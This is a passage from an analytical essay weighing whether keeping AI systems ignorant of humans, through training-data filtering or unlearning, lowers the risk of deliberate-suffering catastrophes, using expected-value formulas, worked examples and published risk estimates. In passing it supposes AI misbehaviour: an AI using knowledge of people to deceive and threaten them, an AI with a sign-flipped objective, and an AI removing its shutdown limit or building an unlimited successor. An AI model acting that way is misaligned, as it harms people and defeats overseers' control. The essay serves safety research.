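| Medicine | 1 billion | Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Medicine | 1 billion | Filtering documents and training against medicine | 2.1 million |

The numbers for different subjects aren't comparable, because the studies used different tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, which presumably takes less text than learning the answers to technical questions. Comparisons within a subject are fair, and in biology filtering beats unlearning by a wide margin. All the models are very small by the standards of December 2026. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering will work better in larger models, but larger models learn more from each example, including, perhaps, the few documents that a filter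 misses.

### Why people are harder to filter out than pathogens

These experiments succeeded with subjects that make up a small part of what people write. In a Wikipedia experiment in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), articles classified as biology made up only 3.7% of the training text, and much of the rest was about culture, history and society. A filter for human psychology would have to remove most of those articles, along with novels, news reports, advice columns and hotel reviews. A list of forbidden words would have to include "want", "afraid" and "sorry". The filter might leave only technical data, such as tables of melting points, and some mathematics.

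No one has a good account of which texts teach a model about minds. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) listed that question as one for a future experiment. Stories may matter most, or arguments, or just the ordinary use of words such as "because" and "but". Filtering out only psychology textbooks would probably remove the names of things that the model would still learn from the remaining texts.

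Removing knowledge of people after training would be harder still, because that knowledge is mixed up with so much else. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models that kept biology separate from other subjects to different degrees, then applied three unlearning methods. With two of the methods, removing a given amount of biology did about four times as much damage to other knowledge in the most mixed-up model as in the best-separated models. With the third, it did about 1.3 times as much. They didn't test psychology, but it is hard to think of a subject more mixed up with the rest of human writing. Models also use knowledge of people to follow instructions, since they have to guess what the person giving them means.

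Even a perfect method would cause some of this damage. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", defines it as producing a model equivalent to one that was never trained on the data. By that definition, a model that has unlearned a text must also lose any ability that came from it. If a developer deletes a model's knowledge of people and the model still gives tactful answers, the developer has good reason to suspect that the deletion failed.

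O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small number of documents, such as a laboratory technique, but works less well for broad tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which don't require precise knowledge. By this standard, filtering is unlikely to prevent cruelty, but it might keep a model from learning the methods of professional torturers, which few documents describe. That is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal to withhold knowledge of the worst fates than to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to withhold knowledge of people. However, a capable model that knew about nerves and fear might work out the missing methods by reasoning.

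### Learning about people from tasks, code and observation

An AI trained only on formal problems, without human language, could still learn about people because people choose the problems. A set of chemistry tasks focused on a few proteins suggests which diseases people want to cure, and a preference for materials that work at 20 degrees suggests the temperatures they live in. Counting in tens is a clue to how many fingers they have. One commenter on STEM AI said that the format and range of the problems would reveal something about both human technology and human psychology.

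Computer code reveals more about people. Programs hide passwords as they are typed because people distrust one another, dim screens at night because people sleep, and ask for confirmation before deleting files because people make mistakes. Programmers also leave comments explaining why they did things. An AI that learns to write useful software will need to understand at least some of this.

Safety limits may be the most worrying case. An engineer who wants a human-ignorant AI to design a harmless machine could tell it the highest temperature, noise and dose of radiation that the machine may produce at a certain distance. These limits are a short list of what injures people and in what amounts. The list takes up very few bits, but the estimate is that about 20 well-chosen bits might be enough to pick out the worst outcomes, so its small size is little reason to ignore it.

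An AI can use information about people without any concept of a person. For example, an AI that controls a dam may learn that demand for electricity rises every weekday at seven and falls at eleven at night. It has learned when people wake up and go to bed, though it may represent this only as a curve. Such an implicit human model is hard to find. An overseer with transparency tools could look for the parts of a language model that respond to the word "sleep", but wouldn't know to look for a curve in the AI that controls the dam.

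There is no agreed test for whether a system models people. Garrabrant considered checking for mutual information between a system's internals and human beings. A participant in the 2021 conversation objected that this test would be too easy to meet, because people are physical objects and any system that knows physics has some information about them. A proper test would have to exclude whatever follows from physics and other background facts. Garrabrant agreed that mutual information was not the right measure and suspected that the right one hadn't been invented.

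An AI would learn the most about people from what it observes once it starts work in the world. Shah and colleagues developed a method that infers a person's wishes from an unbroken vase, which shows how much an ordinary room can reveal. A developer can prevent this by giving the AI no cameras or internet access and letting it return only proofs or designs. The AI might then stay ignorant of people for a long time. An AI that runs power stations or mines is unlikely to stay ignorant, because people are among the main causes of what happens there.

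A narrow AI system in a sandbox could plausibly stay ignorant of people, but a general one that acts in the world is unlikely to. Systems between these two know something about people, though less than current language models do.

### Is partial ignorance worse than either extreme?

A little knowledge of people might be more dangerous than none or a lot. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik draws a curve that suggests why. It shows the risk of a near miss, in which an AI's goals are close enough to human values to involve people but wrong enough to hurt them. If nobody does any research on aligning AI with human values, the result might be an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and the risk of a near miss is roughly zero. The risk is also zero if the research succeeds perfectly, and it peaks somewhere in between, like government revenue on the Laffer curve in economics.

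One such case is an AI that sets out to fill the universe with happy creatures but makes mentally ill ones, which Tomasik calls MisconfiguredMinds. Persuading the AI to care about animals as well, however well meant, could increase the harm. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. It might then create many more creatures, all with the same defect. An AI that cared only about reducing suffering would avoid this disaster because it would not try to fill the universe with creatures.

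Tomasik's curve depends on the amount of alignment research, not on how much an AI knows. To apply it to ignorance, one has to assume that an AI's goals become more human as it learns more about people. Let x be the share of human values that an AI picks up in training. Suppose that the chance that its goals concern people at all is x, and that the chance that it gets those goals badly wrong is 1 − x. The risk of a near miss is then x(1 − x). This formula is only an illustration, but it has the right shape:

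| Share of human values learned | Risk of a near miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 4.75% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 95% | 4.75% |
| 100% | 0% |

If current models are near the top of the scale, a filter that cuts their knowledge of people from 95% to 80% more than triples the risk. To make the model as safe as before, the filter would have to cut that knowledge to 5%. A developer who can't filter that thoroughly might do better not to filter at all.

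There is some experimental evidence that partial ignorance can be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and harmful text from the training data and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because a model has to recognise harm to refuse to take part in it. But Rathi and Radford found the opposite with medicine. Models that knew little about it learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A model can apparently learn to avoid a subject it hardly knows, as long as it can tell when the subject comes up.

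The assumption behind the curve is also open to doubt, because an AI can learn more about people without changing its goals. Tomasik expects that even an AI with a flipped sign would eventually understand what people had intended, but doubts that it would care. Similarly, in MisconfiguredMinds, once the AI's goal is based on the wrong idea of a happy mind, reading more psychology won't change that goal. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems doesn't become a near miss by learning that people sleep at night. That knowledge makes it somewhat better at deceiving and threatening them and, if it has a reason to avoid harming them, somewhat less likely to do so by mistake.

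Partial ignorance is most dangerous in an AI whose job is to look after people. Suppose the developers of a system that runs care homes filtered out everything about pain, so that an error could never lead it to cause pain on purpose. The system would keep the residents clean, fed and alive for as long as possible, without knowing that some of them were in agony. The same filter would do little harm in a system that designs bridges.

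## How much expected harm the trade removes

A human-ignorant AI trades a lower risk of targeted suffering for what may be a higher risk of indifferent harm. To judge the trade, a developer can compare its expected disvalue with that of an ordinary AI, which learns about people as language models do. Take plain extinction, the quick death of everyone, as one unit. Suppose the ordinary AI has a probability *t* of causing a targeted-suffering catastrophe, which is *k* times as bad as extinction, and a probability *i* of causing an indifferent catastrophe, which is on average *m* times as bad. Its expected disvalue is:

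k·t + m·i

For the human-ignorant AI, the probability of a targeted catastrophe is lower by *a* and the probability of an indifferent one is higher by *b*. This AI is also less useful, so people miss out on benefits worth *L* in the same unit. (If *L* is 0.01, losing them is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.) Its expected disvalue is:

k·(t − a) + m·(i + b) + L

The trade pays if the second total is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

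k·a > m·b + L

The starting probabilities cancel out, so a developer needs to know how much an AI system's ignorance of humans changes each risk, but not how large the risks were to begin with.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose ignorance cuts the risk of a targeted catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.001% and raises the risk of an indifferent one from 10% to 15%. Then *a* is 0.00009 and *b* is 0.05. If every indifferent catastrophe is plain extinction and no benefits are lost, *m* is 1 and *L* is 0, so the trade reduces expected harm when *k* is more than 0.05/0.00009, or about 556. The ignorant AI is therefore a better choice than the ordinary one if a targeted catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as extinction, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

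The AI may acquire models of humans anyway. If the chance of that is 50%, *a* is half as large. The extra accident risk may remain, for instance because the AI drains a reservoir before learning what it is for. In that case, the break-even *k* is about 1,111.

Indifferent catastrophes may also be worse than plain extinction. If 1% of them are 100 times worse because of by-product suffering, *m* is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, and the break-even *k* is about 1,106. With both complications, the break-even *k* is about 2,211. Lost benefits matter less unless they are large. Setting *L* to 0.01 in the original example raises the break-even *k* from 556 to 667.

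The formula assumes that indifferent catastrophes are equally bad on average whichever AI causes them, which may be wrong. A human-ignorant AI is less likely to create conscious simulations of people by accident, but it may have to experiment on people to get information that a language model already has. If the average severity is 1.5 for the ordinary AI and 1 for the ignorant one, the expected disvalue of indifferent catastrophes is 0.15 for both, and the trade reduces expected harm at any *k*. If the two averages are swapped, the break-even *k* is about 1,389. A modest difference in average severity can therefore matter as much as the difference in how often the two systems fail.

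Ignorance might not raise the accident risk at all, because it also makes an AI's work easier to check. A developer who can establish that *b* is zero or negative hardly needs to estimate *k*. Suppose the risk of an indifferent catastrophe falls from 10% to 9%, so that *b* is −0.01. As long as *L* is below 0.01, the trade then reduces expected harm at any *k*, even if a targeted catastrophe is no worse than extinction. If *b* is zero and *L* is 0.0001, *k* has to be only slightly more than 1.1 for the trade to reduce expected harm.

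### Published estimates

Published estimates help more with the overall risk from AI than with *a*. Michael Aird's database, last updated in May 2020, collects many estimates of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its estimates for AI range from 0.05% to 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at about 10% by 2120, based on a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. James Fodor's 0.05% covered only one route to catastrophe, and Fodor warned readers not to take it very seriously. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

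These estimates are guesses more than measurements. AI Impacts, which reviews such estimates, notes that many of the people who made them called them quick guesses or said their number changed from day to day. None of the AI entries in Aird's database gives a separate figure for outcomes worse than extinction.

Some researchers have compared the likelihood of s-risks and extinction without giving numbers. Sotala and Gloor consider the two comparable. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technologies that people worried about AI already expect. But Daniel thought evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the problem. Suffering might also occur without it, for example if the first artificial minds could suffer but couldn't tell anyone.

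If Daniel is right, high estimates of s-risk mostly count against human-ignorant AI, because accidental suffering increases *m* but not *a*. Suppose an indifferent AI is five times as likely to cause plain extinction as an s-risk, and the s-risk would be 100 times as bad as extinction. One in six indifferent catastrophes would then be an s-risk, *m* would be 17.5, and the break-even *k* in the worked example would rise to about 9,700.

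A forum discussion, *How likely are s-risks*, gives a different ranking. One participant saw no consensus but described a common view that s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or success. The participant thought this view made sense when the main worry was a reversed objective, since nearly every other failure would just kill people. The participant was more worried about an AI that faithfully obeys a sadist, but gave no probability.

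A sadistic owner would reduce *a*, because the owner can supply much of the knowledge that a human-ignorant AI lacks. Suppose half of the 0.01% risk comes from errors and half from cruel owners, and ignorance removes 90% of the risk from errors but only 20% of the risk from cruel owners. Then *a* falls from 0.009 to 0.0055 percentage points, and the break-even *k* rises from 556 to about 909.

The only estimates for a reversed objective come from *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. One commenter started at one in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, reasoning that such a bug had already occurred at a major AI company and that greater care in future would make it only about ten times less likely. Another commenter, who had often reversed an objective by mistake, gave a figure of under one in a million, assuming the reversal had already happened. This commenter would have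 gone lower but distrusts very small probabilities. The table shows what each estimate would imply if ignorance removed 90% of the risk, with *m* = 1 and *L* = 0.

| Probability of catastrophe | Break-even *k* if accidents rise by 5 points | Break-even *k* if accidents rise by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 167 | 17 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1,667 | 167 |
| Under 1 in a million | Over 55,000 | Over 5,500 |

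More evidence may not settle such disagreements. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts AI with an asteroid, whose orbit astronomers can keep measuring until they nearly agree on the probability of impact. A year without an AI catastrophe is almost equally likely on an optimistic theory and a pessimistic one. If the annual risk is one in a thousand on one theory and one in a million on another, ten years without a catastrophe shift the odds between them by only about 1%. Other evidence can widen the disagreement. If an AI finds many unknown flaws in software, one observer may conclude that AI is getting out of control, and another that governments will finally regulate it.

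This argument is weaker when developers can measure part of the risk. They can count how often sign errors get into training code and how often tests catch them. But they can't observe how often an AI with a reversed objective goes on to torment a planet, so even a careful estimate of *a* will depend heavily on judgement.

### What different values imply for *k*

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, giving equal amounts equal weight. For them, extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents an enormous amount of future happiness. Suppose the future would contain 100 units of happiness if nothing went wrong, and a targeted catastrophe would replace it with 100 units of suffering. Extinction would make the future 100 units worse and the targeted catastrophe would make it 200 units worse, so *k* is only 2. A classical utilitarian with these expectations should reject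 the trade in the worked example.

But *k* rises if the future is likely to be disappointing, because extinction then destroys less value. Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, considers the wide range of futures in which people or machines settle space but produce much less happiness about 40 times as likely as a near-ideal future in space. If those other futures are neither good nor bad on balance, the expected future is worth 1/41 of the ideal one. A targeted catastrophe as bad as the ideal future is good would then be 42 times as bad as extinction.

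Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, in practice, it mainly recommends preventing bad things. As a rough guide, such a view might treat reducing extreme suffering as 100 or even 1,000 times as important as creating the best kind of happiness. Gloor adds that nobody has a uniquely correct way to compare the two.

To see how this weighting affects *k*, suppose the future without a catastrophe would contain 100 units of happiness and half a unit of suffering, and a targeted catastrophe would again produce 100 units of suffering. If one unit of suffering counts as much as *w* units of happiness, extinction is worse than no catastrophe by 100 − 0.5*w*, and the targeted catastrophe is worse than extinction by 100*w*.

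| Weight of suffering, *w* | Cost of extinction | Severity ratio, *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 95 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 201 |
| 150 | 25 | 601 |
| 200 | 0 | Undefined |

At a weight of 150, the trade in the worked example is only just worth making. At 200, extinction counts as no harm at all, so it can no longer be the unit for measuring harm. At higher weights, extinction counts as an improvement.

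People disagree about whether suffering deserves extra weight. At present, the worst pain seems much stronger than the greatest pleasure, presumably because a fatal injury harms an animal more than any meal can help it. A participant in *How likely are s-risks* expects people to eventually redesign their minds to feel much more pleasure, which would make the potential gains as large as the potential losses. Gloor takes this possibility seriously but notes the rival view that creating happiness will always be less urgent than relieving agony.

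On a view that counts only suffering, the calculation needs a new unit. Let *F* be the suffering expected if there is no catastrophe, and let *T* and *I* be the suffering in a targeted and an indifferent catastrophe. If people lose no benefits, the trade pays when:

a·(T − F) > b·(I − F)

*F* is fixed at 1 here. If an indifferent catastrophe means a quick death with no suffering afterwards, *I* is 0, and the extra risk of extinction counts in favour of the trade. But an AI that kills everyone may go on to spread through space and create suffering minds. Gloor therefore distinguishes such an AI from a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would set technology back. If *I* is 10, the trade in the worked example reduces expected harm only if *T* is more than about 5,000.

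Few people who give suffering priority conclude that they should welcome extinction. Gloor argues that they should not increase extinction risks, partly out of respect for what other people want from their lives. According to a Global Priorities Institute summary, Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* similarly allows that even if humanity's survival made the population worse because some future lives would be unbearable, there might be other reasons to preserve humanity, such as the meaning its future gives to present lives.

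*k* can be limited even for someone who thinks extreme suffering is in a class of its own, because indifferent catastrophes can also cause extreme suffering as a by-product. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes a view on which no physically possible amount of milder suffering could be worse than a single instance of the most extreme kind. On that view, almost any reduction in targeted torment would seem worthwhile if indifferent catastrophes caused only milder suffering. But if 1% of them involve extreme suffering, raising their probability from 10% to 15% adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extreme suffering, while the fall in the targeted risk removes only 0.009. The trade then increases the chance of extreme suffering, and it can reduce the expected amount only if a targeted catastrophe involves more than about 5.6 times as much extreme suffering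 as one of those indifferent catastrophes.

Person-affecting views focus on the people who exist or will exist anyway. On many of them, failing to create happy people is no loss, so extinction is bad because of what the living would lose. Suppose they would lose an average of 40 good years each, and a year of torment is as bad as ten good years are good. Tormenting everyone for a thousand years would then be 251 times as bad as killing them, and *k* would reach 556 at around 2,200 years. (Some person-affecting views also count it as bad to create new people who suffer, which could make *k* far larger.)

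Lost benefits also matter much more on person-affecting views. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes a recent argument by Bostrom that compares building very capable AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without such AI. Suppose a very capable AI could cure ageing, but a human-ignorant AI would delay the cure by ten years. At about 60 million deaths a year, 600 million people would die during the delay, or 7.5% of a population of eight billion. If each death counts equally, *L* is 0.075 and the break-even *k* in the worked example is about 1,389.

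A classical utilitarian would give the same delay very little weight. Gloor quotes an older calculation by Bostrom, who argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. By that calculation, a risk reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point would justify a ten-year delay.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

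If *k* can be as large as anyone likes, a developer can justify almost any sacrifice by imagining a bad enough catastrophe. Even if ignorance reduces the targeted risk by only one in a billion, the trade in the worked example still reduces expected harm if the catastrophe is more than 50 million times as bad as extinction, as a universe filled with torment might be. Critics call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless the victim pays a few dollars.

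In the discussion of reversed objectives, the commenter with the one-in-a-million estimate gave the mugger's claim the same probability, and still wouldn't pay. The commenter chose that number because hardly anyone can make a million statements of that kind and be wrong only once. On this view, a stated probability of one in a million may only mean that the speaker is uncomfortable going lower, and nobody should multiply it by an enormous harm. Another participant objected that refusing a mugger also makes sense because giving in invites more threats. A software bug doesn't respond to incentives, so the comparison may be misleading. The first commenter would respond the same way to a sincere warning about hell, where nobody is being exploited.

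Daniel defends concern about s-risks by contrasting it with Pascal's wager, which holds that people should obey religious commands in case hell exists. The wager rests on one ancient set of books, and there is no good reason to think its hell is likelier than a rival one. Daniel argues that estimates of s-risk draw instead on scientific theories and knowledge of how the world works. This argument reasonably supports taking sign errors seriously, since one occurred in 2019, but it gives weaker support to estimates of how a far more capable system would behave after such an error.

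The sign of a very small estimate of *a* is also uncertain. A human-ignorant AI can't recognise a cruel order, so its ignorance might occasionally cause targeted suffering as well as prevent it. A one-in-a-million chance of causing such a catastrophe hardly matters if the developer expects to remove a risk of one in a hundred, but it cancels the whole benefit if the developer expects to remove a risk of one in a million.

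Whether the worst cases dominate also depends on how unevenly suffering is spread across possible futures. Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, suggests that the amount of suffering may be the product of many factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate. It would then follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few futures can be far worse than the rest. The parameter σ measures the distribution's spread. The worst 1% of futures account for about 9% of expected suffering if σ is 1, 37% if σ is 2, and 75% if σ is 3.

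Nobody knows the value of σ. Baumann notes that the casualties of wars and natural disasters are very unevenly distributed, yet people don't put all their effort into preventing the most extreme events imaginable. He recommends devoting a significant share of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale, although threats are among the best-understood ways extreme suffering could happen.

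Even if the worst 1% of futures contain most of the suffering, they may have little in common. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with a large collection of American English in which 135 words, a tiny share of the vocabulary, make up half the text. Someone who wanted to remove that half would still have to remove 135 different words. The worst futures might likewise include tyrannies, wars between AI systems and vast numbers of suffering robots. Human-ignorant AI would do little to prevent most of these.

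A cautious developer might give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* points to arguments that this can be rational, contrary to standard expected utility theory. A simple way to model this caution is to square the probability of avoiding a given level of harm. A 99.99% chance of avoiding a targeted catastrophe then counts as about 99.98%, which doubles the weight of the catastrophe. Extinction is also a very bad outcome and gains weight too, which limits the shift towards favouring ignorance. In the worked example, the break-even *k* falls only from 556 to about 486.

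In some cases the expected disvalue doesn't exist. Suppose that each time the amount of suffering doubles, its probability halves. Each step then adds the same amount to the total, which grows without limit. If happiness follows the same pattern, the developer has to subtract one infinite total from another, and the formula gives no answer. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson examines a problem of this kind so severe that nobody could compare any two options. One remedy Wilkinson discusses is to replace expected value with a risk-sensitive theory. To use the formula, a developer has to assume that sufficiently extreme outcomes become unlikely faster than they become worse, or limit how much they count.

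### When caring about suffering could backfire

Tomasik assumes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering, which also allows a calculation that leaves out extinction. An AI that cares about suffering can remove at most that millionth, but if SignFlip reverses its objective, the AI produces nearly all the suffering that is possible. If the physical maximum is one unit and *p* is the probability of SignFlip, the expected gain from caring about suffering is at most 0.000001·(1 − *p*), and the expected loss is *p*·(1 − 0.000001). The loss is larger whenever *p* is more than one in a million.

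The result depends on how much worse things could get. Most possible futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make, so an AI whose objective was to make paperclips would remove only those few if that objective were reversed. When an AI's objective is to minimise something already rare, outcomes can improve only slightly by that measure but can get much worse.

By this calculation, giving an AI a concern for suffering is worthwhile if the estimate is below one in a million, so an estimate of one in 30,000 makes it about 33 times too risky. But the threshold depends on the assumed default. If the future would by default contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion on its conclusion. He thinks concern for suffering probably does good among people who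 can study such problems, but he is less sure that anyone should try to build it into an AI.

The calculation doesn't directly support keeping the AI ignorant. An AI could know a lot about suffering without its objective referring to it, and SignFlip, strictly speaking, reverses only the objective. Tomasik half-jokingly mentions an objective that counts happiness and ignores suffering. Reversing it would give the AI a reason to prevent happiness, but none to cause pain. Even when working properly, though, such an AI would have no reason to avoid causing pain, so the designer would need another way to prevent suffering as a by-product.

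### Cheaper ways to reduce the same risk

A developer can get some protection without withholding all knowledge of humans from an AI. Gloor, like Yudkowsky, would keep a full statement of human values out of early AI systems, and suggests starting with a low-impact system that makes the world more stable and gives people time to think. With Yudkowsky's single label for death and everything worse, a developer could also teach an AI what people need without teaching it to rank the worst outcomes.

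Even simpler measures might help. In the discussion of reversed objectives, one commenter thought an extra hour spent checking the code would have prevented the 2019 bug. Another doubted that campaigning for such checks would do any good, because machine-learning researchers might decide that people worried about AI were crazy. But developers who already take the risk seriously can check their code without any campaign.

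Each new measure should be judged by what it adds to the cheaper ones. The table below again uses invented numbers. Its last column gives the break-even *k* for moving to each design from the one before it, with *m* = 1 and *L* = 0.

| Design | Risk of targeted catastrophe | Risk of indifferent catastrophe | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 0.010% | 10% | – |
| With checks for sign errors | 0.008% | 10% | Any |
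| With checks and no ranking of the worst outcomes | 0.004% | 10.1% | 25 |
| Human-ignorant AI with checks | 0.001% | 15% | 1,633 |

The human-ignorant AI is still a better choice than the ordinary one at a *k* of 556. But once the developer has taken the less drastic steps, making the AI ignorant of humans removes less targeted risk and adds almost as many accidents as before. Someone who sets *k* at 1,000 should therefore prefer the third design, which keeps most knowledge of people.

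A limit on how long an AI can run would reduce the severity of a catastrophe rather than its probability. Daniel gives the toy example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, which could happen on the first day, but it would end any suffering the AI was still causing. In the person-affecting example, this limit would keep *k* at or below 251, too low for the trade to be worthwhile. It would also reduce by-product suffering, which ignorance of humans mostly wouldn't reduce, but only if the AI couldn't remove the limit or build a successor without one.

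These comparisons change if *b* is negative. For an AI that designs bridges, ignorance of humans may reduce both risks. The developer could then add this ignorance to the cheaper measures whatever the value of *k*, as long as the bridges were nearly as good.
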